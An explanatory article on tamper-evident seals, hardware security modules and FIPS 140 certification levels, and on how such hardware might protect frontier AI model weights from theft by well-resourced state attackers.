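# Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive hardware for storing and serving AI model weights

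## What are tamper-evident and tamper-responsive devices, and why consider them for model weights?

Tamper-evident hardware keeps a trace when someone opens or alters it, so a later inspection can find the intrusion. Tamper-responsive hardware detects an intrusion as it happens and responds, usually by erasing the secrets inside. Banks, armed forces and nuclear inspectors have relied on such devices for decades. More recently, researchers and policy groups have proposed using them to keep foreign intelligence services from stealing the weights of the most capable AI models. Neither kind of device stops weights from leaving through a connection the operator has permitted.

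Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, arranged in very large matrices. Whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, put the size of some leading models at a terabyte or more. It also cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating about 750 words with the trained weights costs less than half a cent, according to the report, so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense. The developer also can't control how people use the stolen model. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training.

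To run a model, an operator loads its weights into accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs with their attached memory. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so each working copy is spread over several. A few accelerators sit in a tray, which is a server that technicians can slide out. A rack is a cabinet that holds and connects many trays, and a big data center may have thousands of racks.

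### Four properties

Engineers mostly avoid the phrase "tamper-proof", which is popular with marketing departments. *Tamper Evidence* (Smith, 2011), an encyclopedia entry, reports that engineers regard it as an aspiration and talk instead about tamper resistance, evidence, detection and response. Most of the standard comparisons come from *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000) by Steve Weingart, an IBM engineer.

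Tamper resistance makes a device hard to break into. A bank vault's thick steel, for example, slows attackers down and forces them to bring tools. Cash machines also rely on resistance, and their weight was enough to keep them in place until thieves started using towing chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. With resistance alone, the owner may never learn of a break-in if the burglar tidies up afterwards.

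Weingart's example of tamper evidence is white paint that bleeds red when someone scratches it. The paint doesn't slow an attacker down or raise an alarm. *New approaches to tamper and intrusion detection for safeguards and transport security*, from Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, distinguishes locks, which delay or discourage entry, from seals, which need only record that entry took place. A seal therefore reveals tampering only if someone inspects it.

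In a burglar alarm, the contact on the window frame detects an opening, and the siren or the call to the guards is the response. Weingart's survey treats the two as one thing, but a year earlier *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses* (Weingart, 1999) had listed them separately. It put membranes and sensors for temperature, radiation and voltage under detection, and zeroization (the rapid erasure of secrets) under response. The distinction is useful because a sensor can trip as designed while the erasure comes too late. A siren may be enough where guards are close by, but a device standing alone has to protect itself, so designers of such devices turn to erasure.

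Real systems combine these properties. Weingart recommends putting a tamper-evident layer over a tamper-resistant or tamper-responsive one, because an attack on a strong enclosure may take days, and a regular audit may find the first scratches before the attacker gets through.

Which property matters most depends on the threat. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of hardware that would enforce rules on AI chips, tamper-evident enclosures suit cases where someone can inspect the accelerators and misuse does not have to be prevented immediately. They are also probably quicker and simpler to build, since they need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They are poorly suited to weight theft, which does have to be prevented immediately. Weingart observed that information can be stolen without leaving the place where its owner keeps it. Thieves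 can use copied weights as soon as they have them, and an inspector who later finds a broken seal cannot take the copy back.

### Weights in storage and weights in use

Stored weights can be kept encrypted, so the file is useless to anyone without the key. A common type of key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, about 30 billion times smaller than a terabyte file. With encryption, an operator can guard this key instead of guarding the file on every disk and cable it touches. A small sealed device can hold the key and erase it if an intruder opens the device, which makes the whole file unreadable at once, provided no other copy of the key exists.

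Smallness has a cost, though. Computers leak information through their power consumption, radio emissions and even sound. Many experts, RAND reports, think these side channels far too slow to carry a full set of weights, but an attacker can use them to get a key. Some arithmetic shows the gap. One of RAND's suggested safeguards for researchers who work with weights is an output limit of 400 kilobytes per hour. At that rate a terabyte takes about 285 years to leave the building. A key takes less than a second. (The 285 years is generous, since compressed or partial copies of a model may still work well. RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, which still leaves nearly three decades.)

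Serving a model breaks this arrangement. An accelerator answers a request by multiplying the weights by numbers that represent the user's text, so the machine must first decrypt the weights. They then stay readable in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs, and an attacker who can read that memory doesn't need the key. The owner must now protect the inside of every chip that serves the model, not just the small device that holds the key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for tamper protection that covers the computing cores and memory of accelerators. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the top level in RAND's framework for protecting weights.

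Some commercial chips already offer part of this protection through confidential computing, a set of processor features that encrypt and isolate a running workload so that the machine's operating system or an administrator at the cloud company cannot read it. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that it was the strategic next step. But RAND also noted in 2024 that the GPU versions did not protect against physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that commercial threat models still excluded such attacks. This means vendors do not undertake to stop someone who opens the server tray and attaches probes.

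Tamper-responsive enclosures would fill that gap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes adapting existing enclosures to protect a single AI device, a server or a whole rack, and to delete weights and keys when they detect tampering. The adaptation may take substantial work. RAND describes a more ambitious device, related to the hardware security module, the small sealed computer that banks use for cryptographic keys. It would hold the weights and do all the computation on them inside its own enclosure. RAND knew of no existing example. In 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, listed among the open problems whether inference (running a trained model) could continue at all at this level of protection.

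### The attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by resources and skill. The fourth category covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 of these operations a year. The fifth covers the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an operation as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with infrastructure and access built by their state over decades.

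Even the budget probably understates the problem. RAND warns that states reuse their tools, so one more operation can cost them far less than it would cost an outsider starting from nothing.

Such an attacker can also mount a close-access operation, in which an agent or an insider physically reaches the target or its supply chain. RAND lists seven physical routes to weights, from walking up to a server to seizing the building by military force, and treats supply-chain attacks separately. Its examples are often mundane. Attackers posing as overnight janitors put devices that record keystrokes on computers at the Sumitomo Mitsui bank in London. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program, a mechanic reportedly plugged in a USB device. A cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer costs $180.

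An intruder doesn't have to carry data out of the building to steal it. They can plant a device that waits until a legitimate user unlocks the system, and RAND concludes that encryption alone cannot keep out an attacker who has had physical access. To be worth building, an enclosure for weights must stop the first intrusion or at least reveal it.

RAND's interviewees agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and much less about physical attacks. They disagreed widely about whether anyone can defend against the fifth category of attacker, a top-priority state operation. Some thought the Level 3 measures, meant for criminal syndicates and insiders, would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder such an operation. RAND judged Level 5 unachievable in 2024. The people who devised the levels, writing for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank,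 say that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. They want the government to help bring anti-tamper technology into standard hardware, including some technology it has not yet shared.

### Why interest has grown

Today, model weights are protected from outsiders mostly by software, and software has flaws. RAND counted almost 30,000 publicly reported critical vulnerabilities over a decade. According to IFP, leading AI companies may depend on up to billions of lines of code, which is too much to check by hand.

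AI has made this worse for defenders by speeding up the search for vulnerabilities. In May 2025 someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. Thiergart described this at the time as a relatively high bar for a model, but it looks low now. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reports that AI systems solved fewer than 14% of real-world coding tasks in early 2024, and that the top models solved more than 75% by late 2025. It lists attackers' use of AI to find vulnerabilities among the new risks that defenders face. The number of flaws may be growing too, since AI was producing about half of Google's new code by early 2026, and evaluations show that current systems often write insecure code.

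Defenders can use the same tools to audit and patch, but they tend to be slower. They have to test and approve a fix, then install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that still lacks it. Protections that hold even after the software has failed are therefore appealing. Candidates include a tamper-responsive enclosure and a physical cap on how much data can flow out of the area that holds the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap low enough that stealing a whole model would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must legitimately cross the same boundary.

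Hardware protections still rely on some software. Accelerators run firmware, the built-in code that controls the chip, and an attacker who can modify it can switch off memory isolation and the other protections that depend on it. Realistically, using hardware reduces the amount of code that must be trusted and puts that code somewhere harder to reach.

Experts in the field seem to think that gain is worth pursuing. When Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research to rank priorities for AI security, confidential computing came fourth in importance and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" came eighth, though the module's description uses the more cautious term "tamper-resistant". The ranking reflects what a small group would like to have, not whether anyone can build the module.

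### Leaving by the front door

A machine that serves a model has to accept requests and return answers, so its enclosure must have at least one opening. An attacker can use that opening without touching the mesh or the seal.

Attackers can misuse authorized access in several ways. If a company gives its researchers a tool that returns any single weight on request, a script can call it repeatedly until it has the entire model. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary customer access to recover part of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices that convert words into numbers. Others train a new model on the answers of the old one, a method called distillation, which copies behavior without copying any weights. Thiergart and colleagues worry that a compromised server could send an accelerator a series of individually authorized operations that together leak secrets.

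RAND concedes that its own sealed device "does not protect against abuse of legitimate APIs", the interfaces through which other programs send requests to a model. Such a device needs a short, fixed list of permitted operations, and the cap on outgoing data also helps. Authorized people are harder to constrain. Companies copy whole models for legitimate reasons, such as opening a new data center, and RAND proposes that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy. If an attacker has recruited or deceived the approvers, the copy will be authorized and the sensors on the old racks will detect no tampering.

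## How do seals work, and how often are they defeated?

Seals are the simplest tamper-evident devices, and people have used them for at least 7,000 years. In the ancient Near East, an owner would press a carved stamp into the wet clay stopper of a jar. A thief could easily break the clay, but didn't have the stamp to mark a new stopper. Roger Johnston, a physicist who led a team at Los Alamos that tried to defeat hundreds of seal designs, estimated in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) that people in the United States install or inspect probably well over 10 million seals a day. Much of the public evidence on how well seals work comes from his team.

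A seal is meant to show that someone has opened a container, not to keep them out as a lock does. Breaking a seal doesn't defeat it, because the next inspector will see the damage. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, defines defeating a seal as removing it and then resealing the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without anyone noticing. To catch this, an inspector has to confirm that the seal is the one a colleague installed. The seal therefore needs a unique feature, such as a serial number or a random pattern, which the colleague must have recorded. The inspector also needs training in what to look for, because Johnston considers defeating a seal mainly a matter of fooling people.

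The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, uses seals to detect access to material between its visits. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that inspectors visiting Iran would first aim to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Two days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to let inspectors in. The seals could not help show what had happened to the uranium until inspectors were able to examine them.

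### The main types

Johnston put the number of modern seal types at more than 5,000. Adhesive labels and thin films tear or deform when someone peels them. They cost little and fit across the seam of almost any box, including a server. Straps and wire loops pass through a hasp or around a handle, and their ends lock into a body that nobody should be able to reopen without visible damage. Some are strong enough to double as locks, but Johnston considers these a compromise, neither the best seal nor the best lock for a job.

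A serial number identifies most of these seals, but a random pattern is harder to copy because nobody designed it. A cheap version is glitter nail varnish over a screw. The owner photographs the flakes and compares them with a later photograph. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) described a similar method that uses a box of beads. An inspector flips between images from before and after, and any bead that has moved seems to jump. The beads cover the whole volume of a container, whereas a label covers only a seam.

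Seals identified by random patterns can still give false alarms. In *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (2024), White, Parada and colleagues describe a coin-sized prototype they built at Sandia, another US nuclear weapons laboratory. They filled it with fragments of colored beads, whose arrangement identifies the seal, and soaked the beads in a chemical that turns them black if air gets in. Of 83 prototypes, one went black without tampering and four more did so when the team inserted the wire. Aging was a bigger problem, because after three or four months at room temperature the seals could become dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for opened ones. At 55°C they darkened visibly within days, which would be a concern in the hot air behind a server.

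Fiber-optic loop seals are either passive or active. To check a passive seal, an inspector photographs the end of its fiber bundle and compares the photo with an earlier one. The two will differ if someone has cut or replaced the bundle. An active seal uses a battery to send a pulse of light around the loop at intervals, and records a break if the light doesn't arrive.

Other electronic seals record when someone opened the container. Johnston's team built one called the Time Trap for less than $8 in parts. He thinks the main weakness of ordinary seals is that they must preserve evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide or erase it. The Time Trap instead stores a secret key that only its owner knows. When the container opens, the seal displays the time and a short code calculated from the time and the key, then erases the key within microseconds.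 If an intruder has already opened the container, the seal can no longer produce the right code when the owner opens it. An intruder has a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing a two-byte key.

Johnston calls this stored secret "anti-evidence". It also exposes inspectors who skip visits, because they cannot report the correct code without going to the seal. Johnston and Warner's list of problems begins with "Nobody is interested in better seals." They also acknowledged drawbacks including battery life, false alarms and the work of managing the keys.

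### From issue to disposal

The IAEA's older metal seal, in use since the 1960s, is small but takes a lot of work to use and check. Before a seal goes into the field, someone gives it an ID number and scratches a random pattern into it by hand. At a nuclear plant, an inspector loops a wire through the lid of a cask, for example, and snaps a copper cap over the wire's ends. On a later visit, an inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and fits a new seal. The old seal is sent back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff check the markings inside it.

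Johnston calls the procedures for handling a seal, from buying it to training the people who inspect it, the seal's "use protocol". The protocol can fail at any stage. An attacker may get access to the stock of unused seals. The person who applies a seal may be working for the attacker, or may pick up the wrong seal by mistake. Someone may alter the records. Most inspectors have no genuine seal to compare with the one they are checking. Many companies also dispose of used seals carelessly, and counterfeiters can make use of them.

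Seals also become less secure the longer they stay in place. White and colleagues point out that an adversary has more time to plan an attack, so good programs replace seals periodically. Adversaries also have more time to plan attacks on an older design, and the design of the IAEA's metal seal was several decades old.

The IAEA now has a successor to its metal seal, the "field verifiable passive seal". According to the agency, it is made of aluminum and polycarbonate, is no larger than a coin and needs neither tools nor batteries. Its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces. The main advantage is speed, because an inspector can check the seal on the spot with a handheld reader and reference photographs instead of sending it back to Vienna. The reader also records who attached the seal, where and when, which staff used to track manually. The IAEA planned to expand its use from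 2023 and eventually to replace all the metal seals. The agency verified 27,900 seals in 2021 and, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), more than 24,000 in 2025. It also has nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras.

### The Los Alamos tests

In the 1990s, Johnston and Garcia reported in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that they had defeated all 94 seals they examined, most of them in widespread use. Their 132 demonstrated attacks took a single well-practiced person 4.3 minutes on average, ranging from three seconds to just over two hours. The average cost was $56, and one person could easily carry all the equipment. Some attacks required the manual skill of an average artist or artisan, but many did not.

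That sample leaned heavily toward simple products, with 28 adhesive tapes and 18 metal cable seals but only two passive fiber-optic seals and three electronic ones. In the team's later work, more expensive seals did not do much better. In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) covered 198 seals, both passive and electronic, and again defeated all of them with methods available to almost anyone.

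By 2006 Johnston's team had studied 244 seal designs in detail and defeated all of them, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards. The median attack took 43 seconds and needed $5 of tools and supplies, and repeating it on another seal of the same kind typically cost less than 10 cents. The team took a median of 12 minutes to think of a working attack, although mastering it often took much longer. On average, each extra dollar spent on a seal added only 0.3 seconds to the attack. Electronic seals were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal was visibly damaged.

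These results show that each design had at least one workable attack, not that every attempt to defeat a seal succeeds. The studies did not measure how often real inspectors miss real intrusions. Johnston and Garcia counted a seal as defeated if the usual inspection for that seal would find nothing, so a more careful inspection might have caught some of their attacks. The tests also came well before the IAEA's new seal, so they provide no direct evidence about it.

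For model weights, however, the tests probably overstate how secure the seals are. The team had access to a national laboratory's equipment and never needed it. A state intelligence service can buy the same seals and practice for as long as it likes, so it would need only the 43 seconds at the machine itself.

### Voting machines in New Jersey

Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, found the same weaknesses in New Jersey's voting machines while serving as an expert witness in a lawsuit over them. Poll workers were supposed to record the serial numbers of the plastic straps that sealed the ballot cartridges. Dozens of official reports showed that they forgot about half the time, according to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*. Without a recorded number, nobody can tell later whether the strap is the original.

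In response to security concerns, New Jersey added three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a security screw cap to each voting machine for the November 2008 election, according to Appel's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* (Princeton CITP). Appel wrote on the blog Freedom to Tinker that he could easily defeat these seals, and he told the court so. In January 2009 the state said it was abandoning all of them and had new ones.

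Appel's success is more worrying than a specialist team's because he is a computer scientist with no background in seals. But it is a single case, and busy volunteers and temporary workers did the checking. Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* reports that Avi Rubin, a computer security expert who experimented with the tamper tape on voting machines, thought that with "great effort and concentration" he could tell when someone had peeled it off. He had not seen election judges take that kind of care, however.

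### Can training and extra layers rescue seals?

Johnston still thinks seals can be useful. About 60% of his team's attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, and another 30% had more complicated ones. Some countermeasures involve small changes to the seal, but more often they are better procedures for installing and checking it. He argues that a modest seal used carefully can detect tampering better than a sophisticated seal used badly.

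The difficulty is getting anyone to take that care. Inspectors need to know exactly how their type of seal can fail, and they need hands-on practice at spotting the signs. Manufacturers are reluctant to explain the weaknesses of their own products, and few users want to pay for the training, even where security is critical. Johnston and colleagues found in 2002 that users almost never adopted the simple fixes. General expertise doesn't seem to be a substitute for specific training, either. At a conference on security seals in 2006, Johnston's team asked about 70 tamper-detection experts to pick out the food and drug packages that a student had tampered with. They did no better than chance. (Consumer packaging is admittedly a low bar, and nobody had taught them what to look for in those particular packages.)

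A further problem in elections, and between rival states, is that the people who must trust the seal don't trust the people inspecting it. Appel (2011), in *Why seals can't secure elections*, argued that witnesses from the parties and the public would need training on the particular seals in use. He knew of no one who had tried this, and wasn't sure it was practical.

Security managers tend to argue that a weak seal may not matter much because an intruder must also get past other layers of security, such as the fence, the guards and the cameras. Johnston (2010) reports in *Layered Security* that at least two dozen times, some of them at nuclear facilities, managers gave him this reason for leaving a weak layer unfixed just after they had seen a simple attack and a cheap way to fix it.

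Johnston also doubts that the layers back each other up. A fence keeps outsiders away, while a seal inside the building is typically there to catch insiders, who have valid badges. A better fence therefore doesn't make up for a bad seal. Layers that look independent may also share a weakness, such as reliance on the same power supply or guard. Johnston accepts layering where people don't yet understand a new application well and need more time, or where the available measures are all poor. Both conditions apply to AI data centers, so layers are reasonable there, provided someone tests each one and fixes any problems they find.

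### Sealing a server tray

A cask of nuclear material may sit untouched for months, but technicians have to open a server tray whenever a part fails, which destroys the seal. A broken seal therefore shows only that someone opened the tray. To decide whether the opening was legitimate, the operator has to match it to a work order, the technician's identity, and the number or photograph of the removed seal.

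Seals don't protect against tampering by an insider who is authorized to open the tray. A technician with a genuine work order can open it, add something and close it again, and the new seal will be valid. To catch this, a second person who knows what the inside should look like has to check the tray before it is resealed.

IAEA nuclear inspectors will face a similar problem at a planned Swedish repository for spent fuel, where seals will need to be applied and removed about once a day for decades, too often for inspectors to attend every time. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* describes the agency's current practice, which allows a plant's operator to apply seals or remove them, but not both. A data center could copy this by letting the repair technician break a seal but giving the replacement seals to a separate team, which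 would inspect the tray, photograph the new seal and take away the old one. The bar codes and radio tags that many companies use to track equipment can't replace seals, since Johnston found them rarely of much use for detecting tampering.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also gives seals a limited role. It proposes a way for rival states to check each other's AI data centers. Inspectors would occasionally examine random samples of any seals used, while continuous monitoring would cover who entered the building and which devices they touched. Cankaya thinks full assurance against a highly capable adversary is unlikely soon, if ever, so he never makes seals the only defense. Sampling suits treaty verification better than protection against weight theft, because a state that cheats on a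 treaty wants to stay hidden and one discovery may be enough to expose it.

False alarms would also be a serious problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends that they be rare and that any enclosure either allow regular maintenance or let the system tolerate some failed hardware. A label loosened by heat looks suspicious, and the operator must then either take a working server out of service or get used to ignoring damaged labels.

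A data center with 2,000 racks of 18 trays each would have 36,000 trays to seal, 1.5 times the number of seals the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025. Electronic seals inside the trays could report their codes over a network, so people would do much less walking to check them. These seals would need batteries to detect tampering while a tray was unplugged. Someone would also still have to examine the trays by eye, given how readily Johnston's inspectors trusted the machine.

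## How does a hardware security module detect a break-in and erase its keys?

Banks use hardware security modules (HSMs) to work with cryptographic keys without releasing them. An HSM's circuits monitor its enclosure all the time, even when the module is unplugged, and erase the keys if something breaks through. Unlike a seal, an HSM doesn't depend on an inspector to detect a break-in, who may come weeks later or not look closely.

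IBM has published an unusual amount about how its HSMs work. Its HSM line began in August 1997 with the 4758, a card that plugs into an ordinary server. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, calls the 4758 the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s. A recent model, the 4770, has the same basic design.

Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, explain why the 4758's designers did not want to rely on tamper evidence. The designers feared that a skilled attacker could open a card, change it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. Most people who unpack a new card also wouldn't know what to look for, and in some applications the card's owner is the person most likely to attack it.

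### From the case to the key memory

The outer layer of the 4758 is a grounded metal case that slows down anyone with a drill and blocks most of the radio signals that could leak a key. A filter on the power supply reduces fluctuations in the current, which could also leak a key.

The electronics sit under the case in potting, a compound that surrounds them and sets hard. The potting also contains the tamper mesh, a dense pattern of conducting lines printed on a flexible sheet. IBM wraps the sheet around the electronics "as if it were being gift-wrapped", in several layers. The only connection to the outside is a thin flat cable that leaves between the folds, because an ordinary connector would need a hole in the mesh. Everything inside the mesh is within the protected boundary, where secrets may exist unencrypted.

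A simpler mesh made of copper lines on a rigid circuit board would also detect a hole. However, Weingart points out in his survey of attacks and defenses that copper lines in a regular pattern are easy to find, and that an attacker who finds one can attach a wire and feed the monitoring circuit false readings. The 4758's lines are not metal. They are made of a material very similar to the potting, so they are hard to see and hard to connect to, and a solvent that removes the potting will probably damage them too. The sheet is also slightly uneven, which makes it easy to cut too deep. IBM needed a new kind of membrane to get this far. Its older designs "were not good enough, or were not manufacturable", according to Weingart (1999), in *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor*. (Some newer enclosures use radio waves in place of conductors, or derive the key from random variations in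 the enclosure itself.)

The mesh detects holes, but an attacker may be able to sabotage the erasure before making one. The 4758 keeps its keys in static RAM (SRAM), a type of memory that normally loses its contents when the power goes off. According to Weingart's survey, chilled SRAM can hold its data for seconds or even hours without power, and the effect starts just below freezing. X-rays can burn the contents in more permanently. The 4758 therefore has temperature and radiation sensors that trigger the erasure while it will still work.

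Attackers may also try to make the processor malfunction. If the supply voltage is slightly wrong or a clock pulse arrives too early, a processor may skip a security check or reveal data it should protect. To guard against this, the 4758 generates its own internal clock signals and monitors its voltages.

The designers also had to decide which abnormal conditions should erase the keys. The supply voltage drops whenever someone switches off the server, so a drop can't count as an attack. Weingart's rule is to stop the processor when conditions leave the safe range in an ordinary way and to erase the secrets when they leave it in a catastrophic way. IBM (2023) applies this rule in its security policy for the 4770 and calls the two responses soft and hard tamper. The table gives the approximate thresholds.

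| Condition | The 4770 stops but keeps its keys | The 4770 erases its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | below 0°C | below −38°C |
| Heat | above 83°C | above 90°C |
| Low voltage | below 4.76 V on the 5 V supply | below 2.4 V on the battery |
| High voltage | above 5.89 V on the 5 V supply | above 6.28 V on the 5 V supply, or 4.2 V on the 3.3 V supply or battery |
| Hole in the mesh | – | always |

The battery powers both the key memory and the circuit that monitors the mesh, so an attacker can't cut power to the circuit and keep the keys. A flat battery also destroys the keys. IBM tells operators to check for low-battery warnings as often as possible and to replace the battery as soon as they can.

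### From a broken line to an erased key

If someone drills into an unplugged 4758, the drill bit cuts one of the lines in the mesh or pushes two of them together, which changes their electrical resistance. The monitoring circuit, running on the battery, detects the change.

The circuit then connects the power pin of the key memory directly to ground. This technique, called a crowbar, drains the memory much faster than just disconnecting the battery. At the same moment, the circuit isolates the memory's data, address and control lines, because current coming in through them could preserve the contents. It also holds the processor in reset. The erasure deliberately doesn't rely on the processor, because an attacker may already have crashed it.

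Smith and Weingart call this near-instant but don't give a time. IBM says the 4770 clears its key memory in less than a millisecond. That doesn't include the time the circuit takes to detect the broken line. A drill advancing at a centimeter per second would move a hundredth of a millimeter in a millisecond, so the clearing is very fast by comparison.

Erasure may not be fast enough against explosives. Weingart's survey mentions shaped charges, which are used for precision cutting and can penetrate at up to 25,000 feet per second. At that speed, the jet would travel more than seven meters in a millisecond and could destroy the erasing circuit before it acted. Weingart does not report anyone doing this to an HSM.

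After a hard tamper, the 4770 never works again because its startup code needs one of the erased secrets. The operator may find a tamper event in the server's logs, or may notice only that the card fails to start.

The erased secrets also include the private key that proves the card's identity. At the end of manufacturing, after the 4758 was sealed, each card generated a pair of keys inside its enclosure. It kept the private key and exported the public one, which a certification authority certified. As long as the card can still sign messages with the private key, a remote user can be fairly confident that nobody has opened it. Johnston's Time Trap seal works on the same principle, but someone has to read its display in person.

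This sensitivity leads to false alarms. Smith and Weingart mention cards that erased themselves because someone stored them in the cold or changed the battery incorrectly. They think such accidents are more or less inevitable, because a device has to respond before it is clear whether an attack will succeed. IBM wanted to save the hardware where possible, so the 4758 had a procedure for reviving an erased card. But the designers had no reliable way to tell a card erased by accident from one that an attacker had modified and rebuilt. As a compromise, they made revival wipe any remaining secrets and remove the card's certified key. The certification authority could then issue a new certificate with a warning that someone had revived the card.

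### Why 32 bytes are enough, and when they aren't

An HSM has very little erasable memory, so the 4758's designers put keys there and stored larger amounts of data, encrypted, in the card's flash memory or on the server's disks. The 4770 works the same way. Its identity key is in flash, encrypted with a key held in the erasable memory, and the server stores customers' keys in encrypted form.

An operator could encrypt model weights with one key, encrypt that key with a master key, and keep the master key only in the HSM. Erasing the master key would then make the weights unreadable.

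A file encrypted with a good modern cipher looks like random numbers to anyone without the key, and no known shortcut does much better than trying every possible key. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. A machine that tested a trillion trillion keys per second would need roughly 10^45 years to try them all.

Erasing a key is also much faster than erasing the data. Overwriting a terabyte at 10 gigabytes per second takes 100 seconds, which is long enough for an intruder to cut the power. Erasing the key also makes any encrypted copies that a thief has already taken unreadable, while overwriting affects only the copy being overwritten.

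A key may remain recoverable after the module tries to erase it. SRAM that holds the same value for a long time tends to retain a trace of it, so the 4758's software periodically inverts the stored bits. Weingart notes that cutting the power is a simple way to erase memory, but cold and radiation can defeat it. Overwriting works even on cold memory, but it needs electricity, which may not be available at that moment. The 4758 cuts the power, while IBM says the 4770 overwrites its keys with zeros or random values. That may be why the 4770 can cool to −38°C before it erases anything, although Weingart saw older memory retain data just below freezing. He considered physical destruction the only completely reliable method, and said designers usually reserve it for the most sensitive cases.

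Copies of the key are probably a bigger problem than traces in memory. If a flat battery or a cold cargo hold can destroy the only key to a model, the operator will want a backup. The 4770 can export a key in several pieces using Shamir's secret sharing. Someone with fewer than the required number of pieces learns nothing about the key, but an attacker who obtains enough can rebuild it and decrypt every copy of the file, even if the HSM has erased its key.

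Erasing the HSM's keys also does nothing to weights that are already readable in an accelerator's memory, and the HSM could not have run the model itself. The 4758 had 4 megabytes of working memory, so a terabyte of weights would have filled the memory of 250,000 devices. Its encryption chip handled about 25 megabytes per second, so decrypting the weights alone would have taken about 11 hours.

### The four security levels

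Buyers can't easily check an HSM's defenses themselves because the test destroys the card, so they rely on laboratories that test against a published standard. The US standard is FIPS 140, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Its current version, FIPS 140-3, adopts the requirements of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, and both have four security levels.

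| Level | Physical protection required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | An opaque casing or coating that shows tampering, or seals or locks on covers and doors |
| 3 | A strong case or hard potting, and erasure when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and triggers immediate erasure |

To test a module at level 3, laboratory staff open any covers and doors and confirm that the module erases its secrets. They also try to get through the case or the potting, and the module passes if getting through would probably wreck it. They check that nobody can slip a probe through the ventilation holes undetected. At level 4, they attack the envelope by means such as cutting, drilling, grinding or dissolving it, and the module must erase its secrets before the testers can reach them. Under FIPS 140-3, a level 4 module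 must also have circuits that respond to abnormal temperatures and voltages. At level 3, the vendor can instead show through tests that such conditions do not compromise security.

The laboratory also has to check that the case doesn't become soft or brittle at extreme temperatures. It tested the hardness of the 4770's case at −42°C and 93°C, just beyond the temperatures at which the card erases its keys. An attacker who heats or cools the card further may find the case easier to break, but the card should have erased its keys by then.

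The top two levels differ greatly. A level 3 module may have sensors only on its covers and doors, so an attacker strong enough to break through a solid wall may not set off any alarm. IBM sold versions of its 4758 card at both levels. According to IBM, the Model 13 had weaker tamper detection than the original Model 1 and received a level 3 certificate.

In October 1998, Smith and Weingart wrote that nobody had certified a device to level 4's requirements for tamper response. Even Fortezza, a widely publicized cryptographic card, had reached only level 2. The 4758 received its certificate the following month and was the world's first device at level 4, according to the team's paper, *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues).

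Level 4 products are still rare. Of the 200 or so most recent certificates listed in atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, only two are at level 4, both for IBM cards. That is a rough guide at best, since the list covers one test laboratory and most of the products are software, for which physical security barely matters. But specialist HSM makers also tend to stop at level 3. Products recently certified at level 3 under FIPS 140-3 include ones from Utimaco (Utimaco, *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*), Thales (Intelligence Community News, *Thales TCT’s post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3*) and Crypto4A (The Quantum Insider, *Crypto4A QASM Module Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Validation*).

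AI accelerators are further behind. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that NVIDIA's H100, a GPU that many AI companies have used, has a level 2 certificate. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, but it doesn't require the device to erase its keys.

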